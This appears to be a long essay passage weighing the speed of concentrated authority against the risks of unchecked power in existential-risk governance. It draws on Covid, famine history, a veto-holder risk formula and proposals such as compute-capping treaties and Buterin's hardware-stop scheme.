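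A country's constitution was also a poor predictor of how its governments responded to Covid-19. Federal Switzerland centralised its response much as unitary France did, according to Toubeau's *The responses of multi-level states to the crisis of Covid-19*. Regional governments had exclusive powers over health policy in both Italy and the United Kingdom, yet Italy centralised its response while the United Kingdom's governments failed to coordinate theirs.

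Premise 4 assumes that the person at the top wants to act. Brazil shows why a country might want regions that can act without the centre when that person doesn't. Its president dismissed the danger of COVID-19. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic excess deaths in Brazil* recounts that in April 2020 the supreme court allowed states and cities to impose their own restrictions, even stricter ones, without federal approval. The federal government went on undermining their efforts and delayed vaccination, and Brazil had recorded over 700,000 deaths by April 2023. Nobody knows how many more people would have died if the president had been able to stop the states. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* notes that constitutional scholars normally worry about leaders who seize too much power in an emergency, whereas some leaders in 2020 "did almost nothing".

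### The warnings from Wuhan

After the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, China built an advanced network through which doctors could report infectious diseases to the central government. Knutsen and Kolvani point out that the authorities nevertheless silenced doctors who tried to raise the alarm about Covid. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group about a cluster of patients with a SARS-like illness. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. Officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. The city's mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from above to release information.

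On 23 January the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, with a few hours' notice. Few democracies could have done that. Once the government had decided to act, its response was among the fastest in the world, but the lockdown came 24 days after Li's message. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had brought in its measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if three weeks earlier.

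Some of this delay was unavoidable, since doctors needed time to identify a new virus. A free press did not guarantee a quick response elsewhere, either. Britain could see what was happening in Wuhan but did not order its own lockdown until 23 March, two months after Wuhan's. Chinese officials suppressed the evidence that would have justified acting, whereas British ministers hesitated despite having it. Supporters of concentrated power usually have hesitation in mind, but a ruler who punishes people for reporting bad news can make suppression worse.

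Speed did not guarantee good judgement later either. In December 2022 the Chinese government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions, when many old people had not had a booster vaccination. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months. The main cross-national studies of excess deaths end before this wave, so they reflect China's success at keeping the virus out but omit the deaths after it lifted restrictions.

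### Famine and the Great Leap Forward

China's Great Leap Forward is a much deadlier example of a fast decision that nobody could check. In a few months of 1958 the Communist Party merged about 740,000 collective farms into some 26,000 giant communes. Local officials, competing to please their superiors, greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state based its share of the grain on these reports, which left many villages with too little to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against other critics. The famine then got worse. Estimates of deaths range from about 15 million to 55 million.

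The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that death rates were higher in the parts of rural China that produced more food per person. They attribute this to an inflexible procurement system that set quotas in advance and could not adjust them when harvests fell. A central authority may therefore do most harm when it does not know what is happening locally, and subordinates who fear for their careers have little reason to report it. *Encouraged to cheat* links Russian regions' under-reporting of Covid deaths to federal incentives and officials' concern for their careers.

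The economist Amartya Sen claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that must face voters risks losing office if it ignores those reports. Preventing a famine is also fairly cheap, because a government can usually do it by giving a small part of the population work or food. Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 under British rule, but independent India has had no famine on that scale.

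Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin dispute the claim that functioning democracies do not have famines, citing Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can answer that these were not really famines or that the democracies were not functioning, but if they dismiss every counterexample this way, the claim becomes true by definition. The cases do not refute the weaker claim that democracies avoid the worst famines, since none approached the scale of the famine during the Great Leap Forward.

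Sen also recognised a limit to the protection. He and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary hunger and disease killed so many more people in India than in China that every eight years the difference exceeded the toll of China's famine. Voters and journalists respond much more to a sudden disaster with visible victims than to deaths that happen every year. An existential danger might produce no visible victims until it was too late to respond.

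### Whether courts and legislatures should give way

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think checks on the executive do more harm than good in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they argue that a government has to trade liberty against security, and that the best balance shifts when a new threat appears. They say the executive has secret information and can act at once, whereas judges know less, move slowly and rely on precedents from calmer times. The executive will make mistakes, but judges cannot reliably tell which of its decisions are mistaken, so their interventions are likely to block good measures along with bad ones. They therefore conclude that courts should defer to the executive until the emergency is over.

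*The Executive Unbound* (2010) adds that this is roughly what happens anyway. Congress authorised military force three days after the 2001 attacks. In 2008, within two weeks of being asked, it gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to rescue the banks, although the House rejected the first version. Posner and Vermeule do not expect tyranny to follow, because they think presidents fear voters and public opinion more than they fear judges.

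That safeguard limits how far their argument extends. The argument might justify giving a president more discretion for a few months, but not creating a world authority that its subjects could neither vote out nor leave.

For *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries during the first months of the pandemic to test the idea that checks on the executive disappear in a crisis. Courts insisted that governments follow the proper procedure for declaring an emergency, and they weighed restrictions on rights against the benefits to public health. In some countries they ordered governments to do more against the virus. In Malawi, the High Court suspended a lockdown in April 2020 after campaigners objected that the government had made no provision for people who would go hungry. Many legislatures supervised the response and passed new laws for it, and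 regional governments resisted central governments.

Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that the conventional theory generalises from national security crises. A pandemic moves more slowly, many people hold the relevant information, and local governments have to carry out the response. Checks are more useful under these conditions, particularly when the best policy is uncertain. Their survey is good evidence that checks can operate in an emergency, but it does not establish that the checks saved lives, and some may have caused deaths by delaying restrictions.

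All fifty American governors used sweeping emergency powers against Covid, and many state legislatures then cut those powers back. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) calls this a short-sighted overcorrection. If so, using emergency powers in one crisis can leave a government with fewer powers in the next.

### Power that appears only in a crisis

Premise 2 may exaggerate how decentralised power is. Schubert (2023) argues in *Crises reveal centralisation* that people make this mistake because they judge power by who makes the visible decisions in normal times. Companies and small countries usually do as they please, so they look independent. But many governments took control of much of their economies during the Second World War, and closed businesses and confined people to their homes during Covid. The United States and other powerful countries have also kept most states from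 acquiring nuclear weapons. Schubert thinks stronger actors usually hold back because of liberal beliefs and respect for sovereignty, but set these aside when they feel threatened. Weaker actors often anticipate this and avoid provoking them, which keeps much of their power out of sight.

This argument is persuasive about power within states. It is less persuasive about power between them, because the strongest countries can pressure small ones but cannot easily pressure each other. Pressure can fail even against a weak state, as it did with North Korea. Covid did little to centralise power globally. Governments closed their borders and competed for vaccines, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement is still not in force.

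Schubert expects the American government to step in if it comes to see progress in AI as a threat to national security. Power that a government doesn't normally use helps in an emergency only if officials recognise the danger in time. If they do, there is less need to create a new authority. But if checks on power give way in a crisis, they also offer less protection against a leader who invents a crisis.

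### Emergencies that last for decades

Climate change may be a better guide to existential risk than Covid, since it requires governments to act long before the worst harm. *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga, 2025) finds no evidence that either liberal democracy or authoritarian rule handles it better. Governments of almost every kind have failed to do enough, including those of the three largest emitters, China, the United States and India. The few existing studies suggest that corruption or economic development matters more than the type of regime.

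Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argue that climate change is urgent and dangerous but not sudden or temporary, so governments have time to pass ordinary laws. In reply, Mittiga asks them to imagine an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless countries begin a huge joint effort now and keep it up for decades. He would call that an emergency, even though it is neither sudden nor brief.

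The example shows that a distant deadline can require immediate action, but a legislature could fund an asteroid defence for decades through ordinary budgets, without emergency powers. Mittiga would allow such powers only as a last resort, when they have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires. He also rejects the choice between Western democracy as it is and authoritarian rule, and would rather give legal authority to assemblies of citizens, ideally chosen by lot.

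### From survivable emergencies to existential ones

During Covid, governments could learn from their mistakes, watch other countries, change course and prepare for the next wave. Nobody can learn from an error that causes extinction. Checks and open debate would therefore lose some of the advantages they offer in a long pandemic, and getting the first decision right would matter more. That favours speed only if the fast decision is also likely to be correct.

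The Covid studies compare average death rates, which can also mislead, because the best or worst performer may decide the outcome of an existential danger. Suppose 20 countries each have an independent 70% chance of handling a danger correctly, and a world authority would have the same 70% chance. If each country can protect itself, as island states did for a time against Covid, at least one will almost certainly survive, whereas a world authority would fail everywhere 30% of the time. If a single failure anywhere is fatal to everyone, as it might be with mirror bacteria, the world authority is far safer, because the chance that all 20 countries succeed is less than 0.1%.

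Ginsburg and Versteeg usefully distinguish between kinds of crisis, but an existential danger may not fit either kind for long. The first person to notice an engineered pathogen might be a doctor who sees strange symptoms, so detecting it would require dispersed information and people who are free to report it. A few days later, containing it might depend on closing airports within hours. An authority built to close airports that quickly could easily be bad at picking up the doctor's report.

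Separate states also make it harder to hide a danger. Thailand reported a case of the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020, a week before Chinese officials confirmed that it was spreading between people. If a world authority suppressed a warning, there would be no foreign government to publish the evidence.

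## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of unchecked action

Delay caused deaths during Covid, and unchecked power caused many more during the Great Leap Forward. Testing premise 5 requires a way to weigh one danger against the other. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock devised one for ordinary politics in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about the rules rational people would choose for making decisions together.

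### The two costs of a decision rule

In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before the group can act. As that number rises, the person expects less harm from other people's decisions. Buchanan and Tullock call this harm external cost, and it reaches zero under unanimity because the person can refuse anything damaging. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort as the number rises. The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs.

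Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. When a majority is enough, the others can turn to someone else if one member demands too much. Under unanimity the group needs every member's consent, so each member can try to claim the whole benefit in return for it. Buchanan and Tullock think that in a large group the cost of bargaining "might approach infinity" if it includes the good bargains that are never concluded. Some American towns let any 20% of nearby owners block a change in how a plot may be used, so the applicant needs the consent of the other 80%, which is far easier to get than everyone's.

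The opposite extreme is a rule that lets any one member order action on behalf of all. If every resident could have their own street repaired at the city's expense, the city would spend far too much on streets. This rule differs from dictatorship, and Buchanan and Tullock point out that a single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less.

Today's world combines both extremes, since many laboratories can act alone but a worldwide ban needs every state's consent.

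*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, concedes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered. If everyone sought the common good and could easily tell what it was, slow democratic procedures would have little point. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but that shared goal does not by itself favour dictatorship, because rulers who want humanity to survive can still misjudge how to achieve it.

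### A formula for existential risk

Suppose the world needs a measure against one danger, and *n* veto holders must all approve it. The total existential risk is then roughly

*R*(*n*) = *h* · *d* · *n* + *A* · *r*^(*n* − 1)

- *h* is the yearly risk of catastrophe without the measure.
- *d* is the number of years that each veto holder adds before the measure takes effect.
- *A* is the risk of catastrophic abuse or error by a sole authority.
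- *r* is the share of that risk that remains after each further holder joins.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose each holder of power adds two years of delay, the risk from unchecked action is 10% with a single holder, and each additional holder halves that risk.

| Yearly risk without the measure | Best number of veto holders | Risk from delay | Risk from abuse or error | Total |
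|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2 | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

For the mildest danger, a sole authority would be a bad mistake, with a total risk of 10.2%. For the most severe, a second veto holder would increase the risk from delay by 20 percentage points and reduce the risk from abuse by five. Adding up yearly risks overstates the effect of a long delay, because humanity can go extinct only once, but correcting for this does not change which options in the table are best.

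A general rule follows. Going from *n* holders to *n* + 1 adds *h* · *d* to the risk from delay. It also cuts the risk from abuse or error from *A* · *r*^(*n* − 1) to *A* · *r*^*n*. Another holder is therefore worth adding only while

*A* · *r*^(*n* − 1) · (1 − *r*) > *h* · *d*

At a yearly risk of 2%, the delay from each holder adds four percentage points of risk. The second holder removes five points of risk from unchecked action, but a third would remove only 2.5, so two holders are best. With these values of *A*, *r* and *d*, a sole authority is best only when the yearly risk exceeds 2.5%.

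Only the product of *h* and *d* matters, so making each holder quicker has the same effect on the best number as reducing the danger. If each holder took six months instead of two years, the best number at a yearly risk of 2% would rise from two to four, and the total risk would fall from 13% to about 5%.

Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.18% a year if the risk is constant. Even if a single measure could remove all of that risk, the best number of veto holders under the rule would be five. If the whole risk fell within the next five years, it would be about 3.6% a year, and the best number would be one.

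But doing nothing would then be slightly better still, with a risk of 16.7%. The measure would carry a risk of 17%, about 7% from two years of delay and 10% from the authority. The formula gives the best number of veto holders, but not whether the measure is worth having. Buchanan and Tullock check this separately by comparing the cost of the best rule with the cost of leaving people to act as they please.

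### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out permanent gridlock, because in it every holder eventually agrees. Suppose instead that each holder has an independent 5% chance of never agreeing, which would leave the world without the measure for a century. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the best number of holders falls from six to five, and the lowest achievable risk rises from 1.5% to about 3.5%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the best number falls from two to one.

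The formula also applies only to groups in which every member has a veto. Buchanan and Tullock explain that winning over any 51 people out of 100 is easier than winning over 51 particular people, because a stubborn member can be left out. Many people can therefore share in a decision with less delay than if each had a veto.

Each additional holder halves the risk only if the holders judge independently. In the earlier example of three reviewers with vetoes, shared mistakes raised the proportion of bad measures that passed from 3% to 18%. Suppose that every holder would approve the same fifth of a sole authority's catastrophic abuses and errors, perhaps because they all belong to one party. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the best number of holders would still be six, but the total risk would more than double, because adding like-minded holders would not block the abuses and errors they would all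 approve.

Giving power to a new holder may also create new dangers. Vermeule (2015) points out in *Optimal Abuse of Power* that officials appointed to prevent abuse can commit abuses themselves. Institutions can watch one another in a circle, but this also causes friction and delay.

The formula compares finished arrangements and leaves out the risk of moving from one to another. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, four holders are better than six by only about one percentage point. Keeping all six would therefore be better if the move to four carried more than a 1% chance of a war that destroyed civilisation.

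Haste could increase this danger. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear…* cites the political theorist Luis Cabrera's warning that if governments build global institutions quickly to control security threats, some members would probably try to secede and the institutions would probably respond with repression. An urgent threat therefore strengthens the case for a central authority but makes a safe transition to one less likely.

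Anyone who wants more power has a reason to overstate the annual risk, *h*. If the true risk is 0.1% but officials persuade the public that it is 2%, people will accept two veto holders instead of six, and the total risk will be 5.4% instead of 1.5%. Bryan Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the justification for a world government that then turned totalitarian.

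Underestimating the danger can do more harm than exaggerating it. If the true risk is 2% and the public believes it is 0.1%, six holders will keep their vetoes, and the total risk will be about 24% instead of 13%. An industry that would lose money from a ban has as much reason to understate the danger as an ambitious ruler has to exaggerate it.

The yearly risk may also change while the holders deliberate. The risk from mirror bacteria is close to zero until some laboratory can make them, which RAND expects to take at least ten years. Five holders who each took two years in turn could agree within that time with little added risk, but a sixth might delay the rule until after a laboratory could make the bacteria.

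### Whether anyone can measure the trade-off

Economists have made a similar comparison for whole societies. In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues distinguish between losses caused by disorder, such as theft and monopoly, and losses caused by dictatorship, such as expropriation by officials. They measure both in the same units and look for the institutions that minimise the total. They describe a frontier along which reducing disorder requires giving the state more power that it could abuse.

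A society that has not reached its frontier can reduce both losses at once. Price controls, for example, give officials a political weapon and encourage bribery and queues, so abolishing them can reduce both losses. The frontier is better in some countries than in others. Djankov and colleagues think that Sweden could pursue either extreme free-market policies or socialism and still do reasonably well, because its people are good at cooperating. The equivalent for existential risk would be greater trust between governments, which could shorten delay without removing anyone's veto.

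Vermeule argues that the best level of abuse of power for governments to aim for is above zero, because a state that prevented every abuse would do too little, too slowly. In the formula, six holders likewise leave a 0.3% risk of catastrophic abuse or error, but adding a seventh would increase the risk from delay by more than it reduced this risk.

The social theorist Jon Elster, whom Vermeule quotes, doubts that anyone can usually find the right balance between these costs. Finding it would require a theory of what counts as a good outcome and another of which institutions produce it. Vermeule replies that reformers can make small improvements and stop when they no longer expect a net benefit. He admits that this might leave them at a local optimum, unable to reach a much better arrangement through small steps.

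This is a reasonable answer for a regulatory agency, whose mistakes a later government can correct. It is much weaker for existential risk, because if removing veto holders leads to a permanent tyranny, nobody can restore them. Reformers can still learn from smaller failures, such as a regulator that hides evidence or a crisis in which consultation took too long, but these failures may be poor guides to the worst cases.

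Surveys of experts are the main alternative to trial and error. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The specialists saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers over three rounds. On average, they gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-driven centralisation of power and a 21.5% chance from dangerous AI capabilities. Assuming governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, they lowered these estimates to 11% and 12%.

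The margins of error overlap, so these answers give little reason to rank one danger above the other. They do suggest that the experts thought the same broad effort could reduce both, although each expert may have had different precautions in mind.

The figures cannot serve as values for *h* and *A*. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below an existential catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments with stricter thresholds, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey's definition of centralised power also included unfair distribution of wealth, which may be very harmful without being a tyranny. Its severity scale put authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths.

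### How many people should share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should hold power in a future where very rapid progress in AI has concentrated it. The estimate is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, assuming that the aim is a future close to the best possible and that any two of these people differ in their values as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

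A larger group of power holders is more likely to include someone devoted to the right values. Suppose most power holders care little about distant galaxies, so the few who do care can divide them among themselves while giving up little in return. If one person in 10,000 would use the galaxies well and another would use them in an incompatible way, the expected share used well is about 1% with 100 power holders and 43% with 10,000, and it levels off at 50% as the group grows further. Forethought guesses that between one in four and one in a million people have the right values and enough commitment.

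A larger group of power holders can also fund things that everyone values slightly. If each person values a shared good a thousandth as much as their own favourite project, a deal to fund it benefits them only if at least 1,000 people contribute. Power holders might reflect better when equals can contradict them, since a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. Most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of power holders from one to between ten and 100.

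The main argument against a larger group of power holders is that it is more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so. If one person could, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people wanted to, adding power holders would help only until there were about 10,000 of them.

All of these rates are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. People who seize power together would also be much more alike than strangers, so ten plotters from the same company might provide hardly more diversity than one. Forethought leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that ruthless people would obtain it. Because of such omissions, its best guess is that the ideal number is above the range.

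People can share power through votes, property and trade without each having a veto, so it would be a mistake to use 10,000 as the value of *n* in the formula. If 10,000 people each had a veto and added two years, the measure would take 20,000 years. A world with very many power holders and only a few vetoes is consistent with both calculations.

In Forethought's models, each tenfold increase in the number of power holders brings roughly the same benefit until the benefits level off. Going from ten people to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 100,000. This makes a takeover by a tiny group much worse than a gradual concentration of wealth among millions. It also suggests that the size of *A* depends on who controls the central authority as well as on whether anyone can veto its decisions.

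### Beyond probabilities

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, some people would object to an arrangement because of how it treats those who live under it.

#### Consent

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose their constitution unanimously. They consider this plausible because nobody knows which side of future disputes they will be on, so each wants rules that are good for an average member. Governments choosing a world authority would know much about their future position, since the United States and China would expect to lead it and small states would expect to obey. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance where one group has a clear and lasting advantage.

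An authority imposed without consent might be justified if it were the only way to prevent extinction, just as people may break into a house to put out a fire. But that justification covers only what the emergency requires and lasts only as long as the emergency does, so it would be difficult to use it to defend a permanent government.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose argument Vermeule discusses, thinks separated powers are valuable in themselves, and that a legislature, an executive and a court should each have its say before the state uses force against anyone. Vermeule objects that this is circular because it values separation for separating. That objection seems too quick, since a person whom the state locks up has an interest in a proper hearing even if the outcome would have been the same. But when a hearing would take longer than the danger allows, Waldron's argument cannot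 show how much risk to other people is worth accepting in order to hold one.

#### Political equality

John Rawls thought equal political liberty was important partly because it supports citizens' self-respect. Porter and Gibbons argue that existential risk is a reason not to insist on democracy, but they leave open whether considerations like self-respect outweigh that reason.

Political equality supports national vetoes less than it might seem. If every state could block a global measure, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much power to block it as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A world parliament elected by equal votes would treat individuals more equally, but it could also outvote a small nation on every question that mattered to that nation's people. Someone who values equality might reasonably oppose both a world dictator and national vetoes.

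#### The claims of future people

People not yet born cannot vote, consent or leave, but they have the most at stake. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) examine the view that we should give significant weight to an institution's effects in the very distant future when judging it. This view initially seems to conflict with freedom, equality and democracy, but they find that the conflicts are less obvious on closer inspection and that some of these values might even support it.

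Future people may have a weaker claim against extinction than against permanent tyranny. Those born into a tyranny would suffer under it and could complain of what earlier generations did, whereas if humanity died out, its would-be descendants would never exist to complain. Some philosophers conclude that extinction wrongs mainly the people it kills. Others think the loss of countless good future lives would be by far the worst thing about it. People who hold the first view should give tyranny more weight relative to extinction than people who hold the second.

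#### Whether lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction

The formula counts permanent tyranny and extinction as equally bad. An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile on totalitarianism suggests that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse. Much depends on what life under the regime would be like. A regime that denied people any say but left them families, friendships and work they enjoyed might be much better than extinction, while one that tortured most of its subjects forever could be much worse.

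Multiplying *A* by a weight accounts for how bad someone thinks tyranny is compared with extinction. If each veto holder halves the risk of tyranny, doubling the weight raises the best number of holders by one, and halving it lowers the number by one, to a minimum of one. At a yearly risk of 2%, someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as extinction should want three veto holders, while someone who thinks it is half as bad should want a sole authority.

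Large moral disagreements therefore have a moderate effect on the best number of veto holders but a large effect on the extinction risk people should accept. If tyranny were a thousand times worse than extinction, the best number would be 12. They would take 24 years to agree, and the chance of extinction in that time would be about 38%.

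## Arrangements meant to be both quick and checked

If each of twelve veto holders adds two years to a negotiation, agreement takes 24 years. Several proposals aim to let many actors share power without each one adding to the delay. Others accept a powerful authority but limit what it may do or how long it may act.

### Starting without a treaty

*Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, challenges premise 1 by disputing that a global problem needs a single global solution. Ostrom recommended polycentric governance, in which many overlapping decision-making bodies act independently but adjust to one another. Cities, firms and national governments can cut greenhouse gas emissions before any treaty exists, partly because they benefit directly. An insulated building costs less to heat, and a city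 with less traffic has cleaner air. They can also copy one another's successes and notice who is not contributing. Ostrom still thought a global agreement was necessary in the long run, but feared that waiting for one would mean missing the chance to prevent disaster.

The idea grew out of research on American cities, which critics in the 1950s thought chaotic because so many small governments overlapped. Ostrom and colleagues compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods. They found no large department that gave citizens better direct service than the smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. Research on shared natural resources has also found many small and medium-sized groups that cooperate, contrary to the usual theory of free riding. Large authorities can also miss what local people know. In the late 1980s fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were running out, but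 the Canadian government trusted its own model until the stock collapsed in 1992.

These findings may not extend to rival states. Police departments in one American city share courts and a state government that can settle their disputes, but nuclear powers have nothing comparable. Some of the climate evidence is also weak. Ostrom reports that carbon dioxide in London fell by 20% in the three years after the city began charging drivers to enter the centre, but the figure comes from a Wikipedia article and includes the effect of cleaner vehicles.

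Local action also loses some of its effect when the restricted activity moves elsewhere. A factory that faces strict rules in one region can move to another, which cancels part of the cut in emissions. A scientist who wants to make mirror bacteria could move too, and that might cancel the whole benefit of a local ban. A country that bans such work also gets no side benefit comparable to the lower heating bills that can come with cutting emissions.

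### Agreements among a few powers

Premise 2 matters less if only a few major powers need to agree, which is the approach Ilya Somin recommends. He adds in a Cato Institute essay that unless a world government were a dictatorship or a narrow oligarchy, its members could disagree as easily as the major powers do, so it might be no quicker.

A small group can sometimes constrain countries that never joined it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began negotiating joint limits on nuclear sales. A country that rejects the rules still cannot import a technology if every supplier refuses to sell it. But the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later built a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The suppliers'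 group has also grown from seven members to 48, and because it decides by consensus, any member can block a decision.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar coalition for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would probably gain a couple of years before the next country caught up, so the two powers would have to restrict everyone.

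The proposal would ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than were used to train some leading models in 2025. It would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would press reluctant countries with sanctions and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on the governing council, so that few parties have to approve changes.

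Having only two members would not guarantee that the coalition acts quickly, since veto player theory suggests that how far apart their preferences are matters more than how many members there are. The coalition would also become a central authority over everyone else's computing. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

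### An authority with one task

The blog essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that the more urgently people want a global authority, the more strictly they should limit its task. This addresses premise 5, because an authority that can do less can also do less harm. Limiting the task may also speed up coordination, since states accept a limited body more readily. The essay's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. If campaigners used the agency to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran, the essay argues, its credibility would collapse and Iran would be more likely to get the bomb.

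The International Atomic Energy Agency has a mixed record. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. Governments then drew up a protocol that lets inspectors look more widely, but only in states that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But the agency can only report a violator to the UN Security Council, where five states have vetoes, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

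An agency that could force a nuclear power to comply would need an army, and the limits written into its charter would be the main thing preventing it from using that army for other purposes. An agency with a narrow mandate is therefore safest when it relies on others for enforcement, although this is also when it is weakest.

The essay also borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a world authority's only job is to guarantee everyone's right to leave their country. Somin values the protection this would give people from oppressive national governments, but nobody could leave the authority itself.

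### Majorities instead of consensus

Under a qualified majority rule, a decision needs more than half the votes but not all of them. Most European Union decisions need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single state can block these decisions, so the rule is also an answer to premise 2.

But an outvoted state can still refuse to comply. In September 2015 the EU's governments voted to share out 120,000 asylum seekers, over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took none. In 2020, after the scheme had ended, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken the law. The Montreal Protocol's majority rule has worked better, perhaps because its members had already agreed to control the chemicals and were voting only on how fast to do so.

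Majority rule may also lead a government to stay out of a treaty if it expects to lose an important vote. Under consensus, it might have joined and accepted a weaker text. When containing a danger requires every state to comply, a majority might adopt a strict ban that every state follows except the one whose laboratories pose the danger.

### Powers that expire

Even if concentrated authority acts faster, as premise 4 claims, it need not be permanent. A constitution can grant broad powers in advance, make them lapse after a set time, and let courts and legislatures review their use. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed letting a simple majority of the legislature extend a state of emergency at first, but requiring 60%, then 70%, then 80% for later renewals, so that an ever smaller minority could end it.

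South Africa has a version of this rule. A state of emergency there lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the votes. But these limits do little if the government can use a looser law instead. In March 2020 it responded to Covid under a separate disaster law, which let a minister keep renewing the measures, and they lasted two years without any such vote.

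In the United States, a national emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, the president has been able to veto that vote, so an emergency can continue when Congress and the president disagree.

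Expiry can also remove a protection too soon. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries, 33 states in all, that would cap the computing power used to train AI. If the treaty lapsed unless all of them renewed it, and each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, it would have only an 18% chance of surviving its first vote. Renewal by majority vote would make survival far more likely. Even so, developers who expected the treaty to end could use its last months to prepare a burst of training, and companies would know when to lobby.

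Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe, and then sets the conditions for relaxing the limits. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond before a country outside the treaty finished building one. But because members could leave so quickly, the limits would depend heavily on their continued support.

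### Easier to stop than to start

With an emergency stop, any one of several people can halt an activity, but all of them must agree to restart it. A refusal under this rule protects people immediately, whereas in Premise 2 the power to refuse is a source of delay.

Medical trials are a rough example, since a trial needs approval before it begins and its sponsor or a regulator can then halt it quickly. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid vaccine worldwide after one volunteer fell ill. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one stayed paused for almost seven weeks.

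Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the idea to AI in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed their approval every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one country's computers and spare another's. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

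The right number of refusals to require for a stop depends on how often the bodies would be wrong. Suppose each body judges independently, with a 70% chance of recognising a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any week.

| Refusals needed to stop | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a false stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 97% | 79% |
| Two of three | 78% | 1.5% |
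| All three | 34% | under 0.01% |

Buterin's rule, in the first row, would almost always catch a real danger, but it would also shut down the world's large AI systems by mistake in most years. A week's interruption might be tolerable. The greater problem is that restarting needs all three signatures, so one body could refuse to sign until it got concessions. Making each signature apply to every machine would stop that body from blackmailing a single country, but it could still blackmail everyone at once.

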